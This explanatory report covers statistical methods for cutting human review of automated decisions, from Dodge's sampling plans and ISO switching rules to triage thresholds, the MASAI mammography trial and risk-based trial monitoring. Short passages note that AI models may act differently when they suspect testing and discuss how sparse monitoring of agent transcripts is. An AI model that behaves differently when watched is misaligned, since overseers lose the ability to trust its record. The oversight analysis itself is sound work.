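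After any update, a system's past record may no longer show how reliable it is. If Doctronic tunes its AI to approve more renewals, the newly approved cases are ones it used to send to a physician, so its past approvals are little evidence of whether the new ones are correct. Restarting the count of reviewed cases after each small change would be safest, but a company that updates its software every week would never finish. It takes less work to run the old and new versions on the same cases and have reviewers check those where the answers differ. This can reveal what the update changed, but only for the kinds of cases included in the test.

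The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI models often suspect they are being tested. They may therefore behave differently in a test than in use.

### When testing alone is not enough

For some systems, even 30,000 clean cases would be far too few. Aviation engineers aim for critical flight systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take about three billion hours of failure-free testing, or some 340,000 years on one machine and 34 years on 10,000 machines.

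In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli described this problem and examined an apparent solution, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote on the output. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would hardly ever fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and experiments had found that separately written versions failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid.

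Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect next. With no other information about the failure rate, and a prior that treats all rates alike, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another t hours is

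**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

A system that has worked without failure for some time has an even chance of working for that long again. After 1,000 hours, it therefore has a 50% chance of working for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of working for another billion. The same reasoning applies to separate decisions. After 250 correct renewals, the chance that the next 250 will all be correct is about 50%.

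This result depends on starting with no other information, and engineers usually have some. They may have inspected the code, proved parts of it correct or run a similar system for years. Bayesian methods let them state how confident this evidence makes them and update that confidence as test results arrive. The danger is that an optimistic starting belief will affect the conclusion more than the test results do. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of driverless cars, Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and colleagues addressed this by asking engineers for only a limited claim and assuming the worst about everything it leaves open.

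Prior evidence can reduce the number of test cases needed. Suppose the insurer's engineers have checked every table against the current policies and are now 90% sure that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. They want to be 95% sure that it is below 1 in 1,000. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if they are right and just above 1 in 1,000 if they are wrong, because those two rates are the hardest to tell apart. The engineers start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the lower rate and need 19 to 1. Each case without an error raises the odds slightly, and about 830 such cases are enough. Without the prior evidence, they would need about 3,000.

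The saving depends on whether the engineers have good reason to be 90% sure. If they were only 50% sure, the same calculation would require about 3,300 clean cases, slightly more than the rule of three requires. Littlewood and Strigini had already argued that, for extreme targets, someone who wants to believe in a billion hours of safe operation after a thousand hours of testing has to be nearly convinced before the test begins. Prior evidence can reduce the testing needed to support a moderate claim, but a very strong claim has to rest almost entirely on prior evidence, and someone then has to test that evidence.

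In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation concluded that developers could not establish the safety of driverless cars by test driving alone before putting them on sale. Using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles.

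Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since covered a comparable distance. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported that November, found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence because injuries are common enough to measure over that distance. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 210. A difference of 82% is far too large to be luck, although the exact figure depends on how Waymo chose the human drivers it compared against.

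Human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would only just support the claim that Waymo's cars are as safe as human drivers in terms of deaths. A single death would leave the question open. The cars also ran on many versions of the software, and each version drove far fewer than 270 million miles.

Waymo's record doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock, because most of the evidence came after release. The company tested its cars with safety drivers, removed the drivers in a few places and then expanded. Passengers and other road users shared the risk while the cars accumulated miles.

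## Reducing review by random sampling

A system that passed its tests in March may be wrong more often by June, so someone has to keep reading some of its outputs. Long before software, factories dealt with this problem by checking a random sample and using the results to decide how much to check next. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to fire, but without any testing, the army might have discovered the duds in battle. An insurer can use the same method to limit the time its clerks spend reading claims.

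### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a plan for goods that come off a production line one at a time. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out its rules, which amount to a short algorithm:

1. Check every output until i in a row are correct.
2. Then check only a random fraction f and let the rest through.
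3. As soon as a check finds an error, go back to step 1.

The plan also allows inspectors to check every nth item instead of choosing at random. This is riskier with software. If ten servers take turns deciding claims and one is faulty, a clerk who reads every tenth claim will see either all of the faulty server's decisions or none of them.

Suppose the insurer sets i at 100 and f at 10%, and the software is wrong 1% of the time. Clerks need 173 claims on average to see 100 correct ones in a row. Sampling then lasts for 1,000 claims on average, of which they read 100. Over the whole cycle they read 273 claims out of 1,173, or 23%. For any error rate p, the long-run share inspected is

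**F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)**

and the share of all outputs that are wrong and escape is

**p(1 − F)**

At an error rate of 1%, escaped errors make up 0.77% of all claims. At 5%, clerks seldom see 100 correct claims in a row, so they read 95% of claims, and escaped errors make up only 0.25%. The escaped share peaks at 1.09%, when the error rate is about 2%. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. It is the plan's main attraction, because the insurer can know it without knowing the error rate.

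While the error rate stays at 1%, the plan stops no more errors than a fixed random sample of 23% would. It does better when the rate changes. If the rate rose to 5% and stayed there, the fixed sample would miss errors in 3.8% of all items.

Dodge's formulas assume that inspectors catch every error they see and that someone corrects each one. They also assume that errors occur independently and at a constant rate. Derman, Johns and Lieberman call this condition "in statistical control" in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*.

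Perfect inspection is the hardest of these to achieve in an office. Reviewers who miss errors also reach 100 apparently correct claims sooner, so they switch to sampling when they shouldn't. The table compares perfect reviewers with reviewers who catch 70% of the errors in the claims they check.

| Error rate | Share reviewed (perfect review) | Escaped errors (perfect review) | Share reviewed (70% caught) | Escaped errors (70% caught) |
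|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% | 18% | 0.87% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% | 31% | 1.56% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 80% | 2.21% |

Dodge's limit does not hold when reviewers miss errors. Even full review lets through three errors in ten, so the share of outputs with undetected errors keeps growing as the software gets worse.

The 1.09% limit also assumes a constant error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but with the insurer's settings that limit is 8.2%. The worst case is software that makes no mistakes under full review and only mistakes once sampling starts. Each cycle would then consist of 100 correct claims, about nine wrong ones that go unchecked, and one wrong one that a clerk catches.

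Critics called this limit unrealistic, and one compared the cause to an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. Claims software can't detect when clerks are checking its work, but engineers may well prefer to release an update when the record looks good, which is also when review is lightest. Returning to step 1 after every update removes that problem. The demon comparison would fit better for an AI agent that could tell when people were checking its work.

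### How long a fault stays hidden

Sampling saves reading but delays detection. If reviewers check a random fraction f of outputs and catch a share s of the errors they see, each output has a chance f × p × s of leading to a caught error. The expected number of outputs up to and including the first caught error is therefore

**1 / (f × p × s)**

With a 10% sample, a 1% error rate and perfect review, it takes an average of 1,000 outputs to catch the first error, or about three days of the insurer's claims. One time in twenty, it would take more than 3,000. If clerks catch 70% of the errors in the sample, the average rises to about 1,430. If the outdated policy code affects only one claim in a thousand, even perfect clerks would need an average of 10,000 claims, a month's work, to find it. With a 5% sample, the lower end of what Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires in its last phase, it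 would take an average of 2,000 renewals to find an error that affects 1% of them.

When reviewers check a random sample of outputs, an average of 1/(f × s) − 1 wrong outputs escape before they catch the first one, where f is the fraction of outputs sampled and s is the chance that a reviewer spots an error in a sampled output. With perfect review, the average is nine for a 10% sample and 99 for a 1% sample. A lower error rate delays the first catch but doesn't change this average.

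The insurer can also choose the sampling fraction f based on how long a delay in detection it will accept. Dodge suggested choosing f so that a serious jump in the error rate would be unlikely to go unnoticed for long. For a 95% chance of catching a jump to 5% within 1,000 claims, (1 − 0.05f)^1000 must be no more than 0.05, so the insurer must review about 6% of claims. If its clerks catch 70% of the errors in the claims they review, it must review about 8.5%.

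Suppose a bad update suddenly makes the software wrong on 20% of claims. A 10% sample would first include a wrong claim after 50 claims on average, and by then about nine other wrong claims would have escaped. Frederick Hillier analysed such jumps in the error rate in 1964. With the insurer's settings, a sudden jump of any size would let through at most about eight more errors than Dodge's limit allows, according to the formula that Hryniewicz gives.

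This is reassuring only if someone reads each sampled claim at once. A factory inspector stands beside the line, but software can decide a day's claims in minutes, before anyone reads the sample. If clerks read each day's sample the next morning, the update would affect all of that day's roughly 333 claims. About 67 would be wrong, and the insurer would then have to find the 60 that were outside the sample. Some of the later factory plans include a backward search, in which inspectors who find a defect also check the other items from the same segment of production. Such a search is easier for an insurer that records which version of the software decided each claim.

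Returning to full review after every error can be disruptive, so Dodge and Mary Torrey published two milder plans in 1951. In the first, inspectors keep sampling after an error and return to full review only if they find another within the next k items they check, with k usually equal to i. This avoids a full review after an isolated mistake but delays it when errors come in a burst. In the second plan, inspectors also check the next four outputs after any error, so they can catch a burst sooner. If an update had made 20% of claims wrong, they would find another error among those four 59% of the time.

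Other plans reduce review in steps. Inspectors might check a third of outputs, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh. They would move down a step after each run of 100 correct checks and return to full review after any error. If the number of steps is unlimited, such a plan has almost the same long-run limit as the insurer's original settings, about 1.1%, and a very good system needs far less review. But by the fourth step clerks would be reading one claim in 81, and about 80 errors would escape before they caught the first. A single burst of errors can therefore do a lot of damage even when the long-run average looks acceptable.

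### Switching rules for batches

Many buyers receive goods in batches, or lots. They inspect a random sample from each and accept the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. The main international standard, ISO 2859-1, also covers records and administrative procedures, so the insurer could treat each day's claims as a lot. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current edition, starts with normal inspection and adjusts it according to the results. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarises the basic rules for these adjustments, and the skip-lot entry follows the definition in ISO's final draft of the new edition.

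| Change | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept five lots in a row |
| Tightened to no acceptance by sampling | Inspectors reject five lots while on tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | A score based on recent lots reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject one lot |
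| To skip-lot | The last ten lots meet set criteria |

Tightened inspection makes it harder for a lot to pass, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. The switch to tightened inspection is deliberately automatic, while the responsible authority can decide whether to allow reduced inspection after good results. An organisation cutting back review of an AI system could copy this arrangement, so that nobody has to argue for restoring review while the system is going wrong.

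Each scheme is based on an acceptance quality limit, which the standard defines as the worst tolerable quality level rather than a target. A lot at the limit still has a fairly high chance of acceptance, so the standard relies on the threat of tighter inspection to keep producers' quality well above it. That threat can't influence an insurer's software, so the team that maintains the software would have to respond to it instead.

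In skip-lot inspection, inspectors accept some lots without looking at them. Dodge introduced the idea in 1955, according to Perry's *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990), and the 2026 edition of the main standard adds it. Once a producer qualifies, inspectors check two randomly chosen lots in every five and skip the rest. DLA, the US military's supply agency, approves products for skip-lot inspection one at a time, after reviewing the results for each characteristic its inspectors examine.

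Skip-lot inspection suits a factory where setting up an inspection is expensive, but it suits software less well, because a faulty update that engineers release and withdraw on the same day has a 60% chance of falling on a skipped day. The insurer would do better to spread the same amount of reading across smaller daily samples.

### Deciding when to cut review

A manager who hopes to cut review will probably look at the results every week and act the first time they seem good enough. Ordinary statistical tests aren't designed for this. By the rule of three, 250 claims without an error support an error rate below 1.2%, but only if the insurer decided in advance to check those 250. If clerks restart the count after each error, software with an error rate of exactly 1.2% will eventually produce 250 correct claims in a row. This takes about 1,600 claims on average, including the failed runs,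 which is less than a week of full review. A clean run found this way is therefore much weaker evidence of a low error rate than a clean sample of 250 chosen in advance.

Other tests have the same weakness. A standard test with a 5% risk of a false result has about a 19% risk if someone checks the results ten times as the data accumulate, and a false result is certain if the checking continues indefinitely. Dodge's plan avoids the problem because its formulas include the cases where a bad system reaches the sampling stage by luck.

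In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald designed a test that allows a decision after each observation. Suppose the insurer would cut review if the error rate were 0.5% and keep full review if it were 2%, and accepts a 5% risk of each mistake. It keeps a running score, starting at 1, of how much better the results fit 0.5% than 2%. Each correct claim multiplies the score by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, and each wrong one divides it by four. The insurer cuts review if the score reaches 19 and keeps full review if it falls to 1/19.

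If the first 194 claims are all correct, that is enough to cut review, and each error adds about 91 to the number needed. Three errors in the first 80 claims are enough to decide against cutting it. Wald's approximations give an average of about 320 claims if the software is good and 210 if it is bad, while a test of fixed size with the same risks of a wrong decision needs more than 500. If the true error rate is between the good and bad rates, at 1% for example, the test tends to take longer and could lead to either decision.

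Girshick (1954), in *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control*, applied sequential testing to continuous production. With one choice of settings, clerks would read one random claim from every ten until they found a fifth error, then check how many claims they had read. If they had read at least 450, they would continue sampling. If they had read only 300, they would fully check the next 150 groups of ten. With perfect review, this plan guarantees that escaped errors stay within 1% in the long run even if the error rate changes, compared with 8.2% for Dodge's plan under the same conditions.

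Wald's test compares two error rates chosen in advance. A confidence sequence instead gives a range for the error rate after every check, with a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true rate. A manager can therefore look at the results at any time and stop checking whenever the range is narrow enough. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) traces the idea to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967.

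One way to build such a sequence resembles betting. Suppose the insurer wants to show that its error rate is below 1%. It imagines starting with £1 and betting on each checked claim, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. If the rate is really 1% or more, betting on fewer errors has at most a one in twenty chance of turning £1 into £20, however long the betting lasts. Reaching £20 is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%. An insurer that bets as though the rate were 0.2% reaches £20 after 373 correct claims in a row, and each error adds 200 to the number needed. A test with a fixed sample size needs only 299 correct claims, but the insurer fails it if the sample contains a single error.

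### Sampling the outputs of AI systems

Recent research applies these methods to AI outputs, often by having a model grade every output while people check a sample. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) considers a company that wants to certify that its coding assistant writes correct programs more often than some threshold. Expert review is the most trustworthy measure but is expensive, so the method uses cheap AI scores and sends cases to people in sequence.

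*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) averages a model judge's scores over all outputs, then uses human checks to correct that average. If the judge marks 2% of claims as wrong, and people checking a random sample find an error rate half a percentage point higher than the judge's on that sample, the estimate is 2.5%. Confidence sequences for both the average and the correction let the organisation change the fraction of outputs people review partway through without invalidating the result. Every output must keep some chance of a human check, and halving the smallest chance doubles the width of the part of the confidence range that comes from the human checks.

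*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses several LLM judges. Its method starts with the same chance of human review for every output, then varies the chance as it learns where the judges are unreliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that even a judge whose ratings only modestly predict people's ratings reduces the number of human reviews needed. It also notes that there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many reviews are needed.

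For *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of 40 software systems, two reviewers independently checked all the output of the smaller automated steps. For the two largest steps, they checked a random sample of up to 40 items per system. A third reviewer settled their 604 disagreements. Independent double review is a strength, but finding no errors in 40 items would only support an error rate below about 7% for any one system. The samples give a much more precise estimate of the error rate across all 40 systems than for each one.

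Frontier AI companies check a far smaller share of their own agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's reporting that 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs were passed on for review. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them, or at most 0.0001% of agent activity. Monitors picked out these cases, so they are not a random sample.

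Random sampling is a poor way to look for rare and dangerous actions. By the detection-delay formula, people who read 50 random transcripts a week and never missed a problem would take about two weeks to find one that affected 1% of transcripts. They would take 2,000 weeks, or 38 years, to find one that affected 1 in 100,000. Monitors that pick out suspicious cases may do much better.

People can estimate how often unflagged transcripts contain problems by reading a random sample, but not by reading only the flagged ones. The estimate's precision depends on how many transcripts they read, not on what share of the total those make up. If they read 50 random transcripts a week for six weeks and found no problems, that would support a problem rate below 1%, whether the agents had produced 10,000 transcripts or 500 million.

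## Directing human review to the riskiest cases

Random sampling gives every output the same chance of being checked, including the thousands that are almost certainly right. If the insurer's software can estimate how likely each of its decisions is to be wrong, clerks can read the doubtful ones instead. In this form of triage, the system gives each case a risk score, people review the cases above a threshold, and the rest take effect unread. Some coding tools also use a classifier to decide which of an AI agent's actions need a person's approval.

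### Setting the threshold

C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, studied this problem in 1957 and again in 1970. When a letter was smudged, a machine could guess what it was or reject it and leave it to a person. Researchers still call the second choice the reject option.

Chow's rule compares the cost of an error with the cost of a rejection. Suppose an output has a probability q of being wrong, a wrong output costs E, and a review costs R. Letting the output through costs q × E on average. A reviewer with catch rate s prevents s × q × E of that loss, so a review is worth its cost when

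**q > R / (s × E)**

Chow gave each rejected case a fixed cost, and this section adjusts the rule for reviewers who miss errors. If a review costs the insurer £7 and clerks catch 70% of the errors they see, the threshold depends only on how much harm a wrong refusal does. The costs in this table are invented.

| Wrongly refused claim | Cost of the error | Review if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
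| A cracked phone | £100 | 10% |
| A car repair | £1,000 | 1% |
| A leaking roof, which gets worse every week | £10,000 | 0.1% |

With a single 1% threshold for all claims, clerks would read many phone claims for little benefit and let through roof claims they should have read.

Reversible errors usually cost less, but only if someone notices them. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs an insurer £20 to put right after an appeal, and £400 if the claimant never appeals. If half of claimants appeal, the average cost is £210. An insurer that counted only the £20 would set its risk threshold for human review about ten times too high.

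Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be reversed. For these, the formula may give a threshold of one in 100,000, and engineers would need about 300,000 error-free cases to show that a group of actions was that safe. It is simpler to have a person approve every such action.

An office might instead set the threshold by how many claims its clerks can read, such as the 1,000 riskiest each month. That makes the workload predictable, but if a bad update makes 3,000 claims doubtful, clerks will still read only 1,000 of them.

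Christian Leibig of Vara, a company that makes breast-screening AI, and his colleagues tested a reject option on past mammograms. According to Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads*, the system refers an examination to a radiologist when its confidence is too low to rule out cancer. In one set of examinations, it could have cleared 63% as normal. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that the AI and radiologists together found 89.8% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist and 84.6% for the AI alone. The combination also gave fewer false alarms than either alone. Because the test used old records, it doesn't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the difficult cases.

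### Whether the scores match reality

Chow's rule needs the true probability of an error, but software can only estimate it. The estimates are calibrated if they match the actual error rates. Of 1,000 decisions that the software rates as 98% likely to be right, about 20 should be wrong. If 50 are wrong, the software is overconfident, and a threshold meant to let through decisions with a 2% risk of error lets through decisions with a 5% risk. Engineers can detect this by grouping past decisions by score and counting the errors in each group, and can then correct the scores so that 98% becomes 95%.

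A calibrated score can still be useless for triage. If the software is right 99% of the time and gives every claim a score of 99%, its calibration is perfect, but clerks can't use the scores to choose which claims to read. The score also has to separate the decisions likely to be wrong from the rest.

Calibration can fail when a system moves to a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports tests of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the AI found more cancers than the first radiologist to read them. Researchers then ran it in shadow mode on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites. The live cases differed enough from the past ones that the threshold needed recalibrating.

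### Thresholds with a guaranteed error limit

Engineers can also choose a threshold without treating the scores as probabilities. They test several thresholds on cases with known answers and count the errors each would have let through. Suppose the insurer wants at most 1% of the decisions that skip review to be wrong, and has correct answers for 2,000 randomly chosen claims.

| Score needed to skip review | Claims that skip review | Errors among them | Error rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
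|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,500 | 6 | 0.40% | 0.79% |
| 97% | 1,650 | 9 | 0.55% | 0.95% |
| 95% | 1,800 | 14 | 0.78% | 1.2% |

The insurer should choose 97%. At 95% the measured error rate is still below 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be above it. If engineers tried fifty thresholds and picked the passing one that let the most claims through, it might have passed by luck. They can avoid this by fixing the order of the tests in advance, starting with the strictest threshold, and stopping at the first one that fails. The chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the 1% limit is then at most 5%, however many they planned to try.

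This guarantee requires no knowledge of how the software works, and it holds even if the scores are badly calibrated. It assumes that future claims come from the same population as the 2,000 test claims. Statisticians usually state a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new claims together would not change their statistical pattern. A new type of policy or a new kind of fraud breaks this assumption, and the guarantee then no longer applies to the claims the insurer receives.

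As with tests before release, the limit is only an average across all these claims, and it is too low if the clerks who supplied the "known" answers missed errors.

### Confident errors

This kind of triage would miss the error caused by the out-of-date table entry in the insurer's first example. The table lists the policy as lapsed, which is one of the clearest reasons for refusal the software encounters. The software would therefore give the wrong refusal a very high confidence score, and no clerk would see it. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because these errors are among the decisions with the highest scores.

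Suppose the software decides 10,000 claims and marks 1,000 as uncertain. Clerks read all 1,000 and find that 80 are wrong. Then they read a random 300 of the other 9,000 and find 3 errors. This 1% error rate implies about 90 errors among the 9,000, more than the 80 found among the uncertain claims.

Triage still helped, because if the clerks had read 1,000 claims at random, they would have found about 17 errors instead of 80. But without the sample of 300, the insurer's records would show the 80 errors the clerks caught and no sign of any others.

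The estimate of 90 is rough because it comes from three errors. The true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 260. Even at 20, a fifth of all the errors would have been missed. If the clerks read 1,500 confident decisions and found 15 errors, the range would narrow to about 50 to 150.

The random sample matters even more when the system changes. An update might make the software more confident without making it more accurate. Clerks would then find only 40 errors among the uncertain claims, while 130 others would go undetected. A manager who saw only the reviewed cases would think the number of errors had halved.

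Clerks should not know which claims come from the confident group, because automation bias may lead them to read those claims less carefully. The insurer can mix these 300 claims in with the 1,000 uncertain ones and hide the scores.

Reviewers can also sample some groups more heavily, as long as they weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 high-confidence decisions involve large sums, and clerks read 150 of these and 150 of the other 8,000. They find three errors in the first group and one in the second. The estimate is 20 errors among the large-sum decisions and about 53 among the rest, or 73 in total. Treating the four errors as if they came from a single random sample of 300 would give an estimate of 120.

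Human reviewers would also miss some of the errors that an automated system makes with confidence. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images for 46 breast cancers found between screenings. An AI had scored 19 of the 46 as low risk. In 12 of those 19, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer in the earlier images, even though they knew it had been found later. Sending these images to a radiologist at the time would probably have changed little.

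### The MASAI breast-screening trial

Breast screening also provides the largest randomised test of triage. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although many countries are short of radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to either double reading or screening supported by the AI system Transpara.

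Transpara, an AI system, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to read the image before turning on the marks.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result, which concerned interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.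 They include both cancers that radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that weren't there to see.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
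| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, because only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group had a score of 10. In an earlier analysis of about 40,000 women in that group, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues found 208 cancers among the 2,875 examinations with a score of 10 and only 36 among the 36,815 with lower scores (*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*). Some of the difference could be because radiologists looked harder at images with a high score. The researchers wanted this effect, and hoped that a low score would discourage unnecessary recalls.

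The radiologists had instructions to recall any woman whose examination was in roughly the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they weren't simply following the AI.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Before it began, the researchers decided to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers, given the saving in work. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the top of that interval is below 1.20, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

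Many reports made a stronger claim, that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* is one example, and a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) also treated the reduction as real. The 12% comes from a ratio of 0.88, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the AI had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

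The AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of this size can't determine whether AI-supported screening reduces them. If the true reduction were 12%, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it. The MASAI results do support the claim that interval cancers did not increase by more than a fifth.

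There is stronger evidence that screening found more cancers in the AI group (338, against 262). If all of the extra 76 would otherwise have appeared within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had about 11 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have appeared after two years, or perhaps never have caused trouble. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which makes it more likely that screening caught real disease early. They found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers within the milk ducts, the kind most likely to lead to needless treatment.

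The trial also can't show what happens if a hospital drops the second reader and changes nothing else. The AI group had fewer readings, but its radiologists also had risk scores and marks on suspicious areas. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The AI group found 1.4 more per 1,000 than the control group with far fewer second readings, so the scores and marks probably more than made up for the missing readings. To measure how many more cancers those readings would have found, the trial would have needed a third group in which two radiologists read every image with the AI's help.

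In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial is good evidence for going from two readers to one in low-risk cases, but it didn't test removing the only reader, as the insurer does when it lets confident decisions through without review. It also used only one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

### Risk-based checks in clinical trials

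Organisers of drug trials used to try to check everything. They sent staff called monitors to each hospital to compare the trial's records with patients' medical notes, often line by line. This was slow and expensive, and monitors busy with individual entries could overlook problems with how the hospital was running the trial.

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the ADAMON study, which randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic clinical trials to either full checking (104 sites) or a cheaper method based on risk (109 sites). In medium-risk trials, risk-based monitors checked the key data for at least 20% of patients, or at least 50% at sites where they had noticed problems. They still confirmed that every patient existed and had given consent, and they checked every entry for one patient at each site,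 since a systematic mistake should appear in any patient's records.

Auditors who didn't know which method a site had used then examined the files of 1,618 patients. They found at least one major violation of the rules for 64.2% of patients at the fully checked sites and 59.2% at the sites with risk-based monitoring. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the odds of a violation under risk-based monitoring were 0.96 times those under full checking, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39. The whole interval was well below 1.82, the limit set in advance for accepting risk-based monitoring. Full checking had taken 2.7 times as much time on site.

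Without the auditors, the risk-based sites would misleadingly have looked almost twice as good as the fully checked sites. Monitors reported problems for 33.3% of patients at the risk-based sites and 61.6% at the fully checked sites, but the gap arose because monitors at the risk-based sites looked at fewer patients. Among the patients whose files they checked fully, the rate was nearly the same as at the fully checked sites.

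Neither method worked very well, since well over half of the patients still had a major violation recorded at the end. Many of these were breaches of complicated trial rules or paperwork faults, such as a missing date beside a signature. Brosteanu and colleagues concluded that simpler trial plans would do more good than either kind of monitoring. ADAMON therefore shows that the extra checking added little, but leaves open whether the remaining checks were enough.

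One result favoured full checking. The auditors found 50 serious medical events that risk-based sites had not reported, compared with 23 at fully checked sites, although the risk-based group had only 14% more audited patients. This was not the study's main outcome and could partly reflect differences between the trials, but an unreported medical event matters more than a missing date. ADAMON also left out high-risk trials, where the risk-based method would have required nearly as much checking as the full one.

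A French study, OPTIMON, similarly compared traditional monitoring with monitoring matched to each study's risk. Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 review, combined the two studies. Patients under risk-based monitoring were 1.03 times as likely to have a major problem that monitoring missed, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.33. The reviewers had moderate confidence that the risk-based method is not inferior. The interval is wide because one of the two results was imprecise, and it includes a one-third increase in the likelihood of a missed problem.

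Evidence on ordinary data errors is more reassuring. *Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* compared four large trials and found errors in 0.40% of entries after risk-based monitoring and 0.37% after traditional monitoring. However, *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* reports that monitors at the University Hospital Basel, which used ADAMON's method, feared that less frequent visits would make them miss systematic errors.

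Regulators have since adopted the approach. The main international guideline for clinical trials, ICH E6, has required risk-based methods since 2016. According to Efor's *Risk-Based Monitoring and the impact of ICH E6 (R3) on clinical trials*, the current version, E6(R3), dates from 6 January 2025 and took effect in the EU that July. Under it, organisers identify the factors most critical to a trial's quality and choose monitoring methods to suit its risks. According to IntuitionLabs, a second annex from June 2026 extends this to trials that take place partly outside hospitals or use data from routine care.

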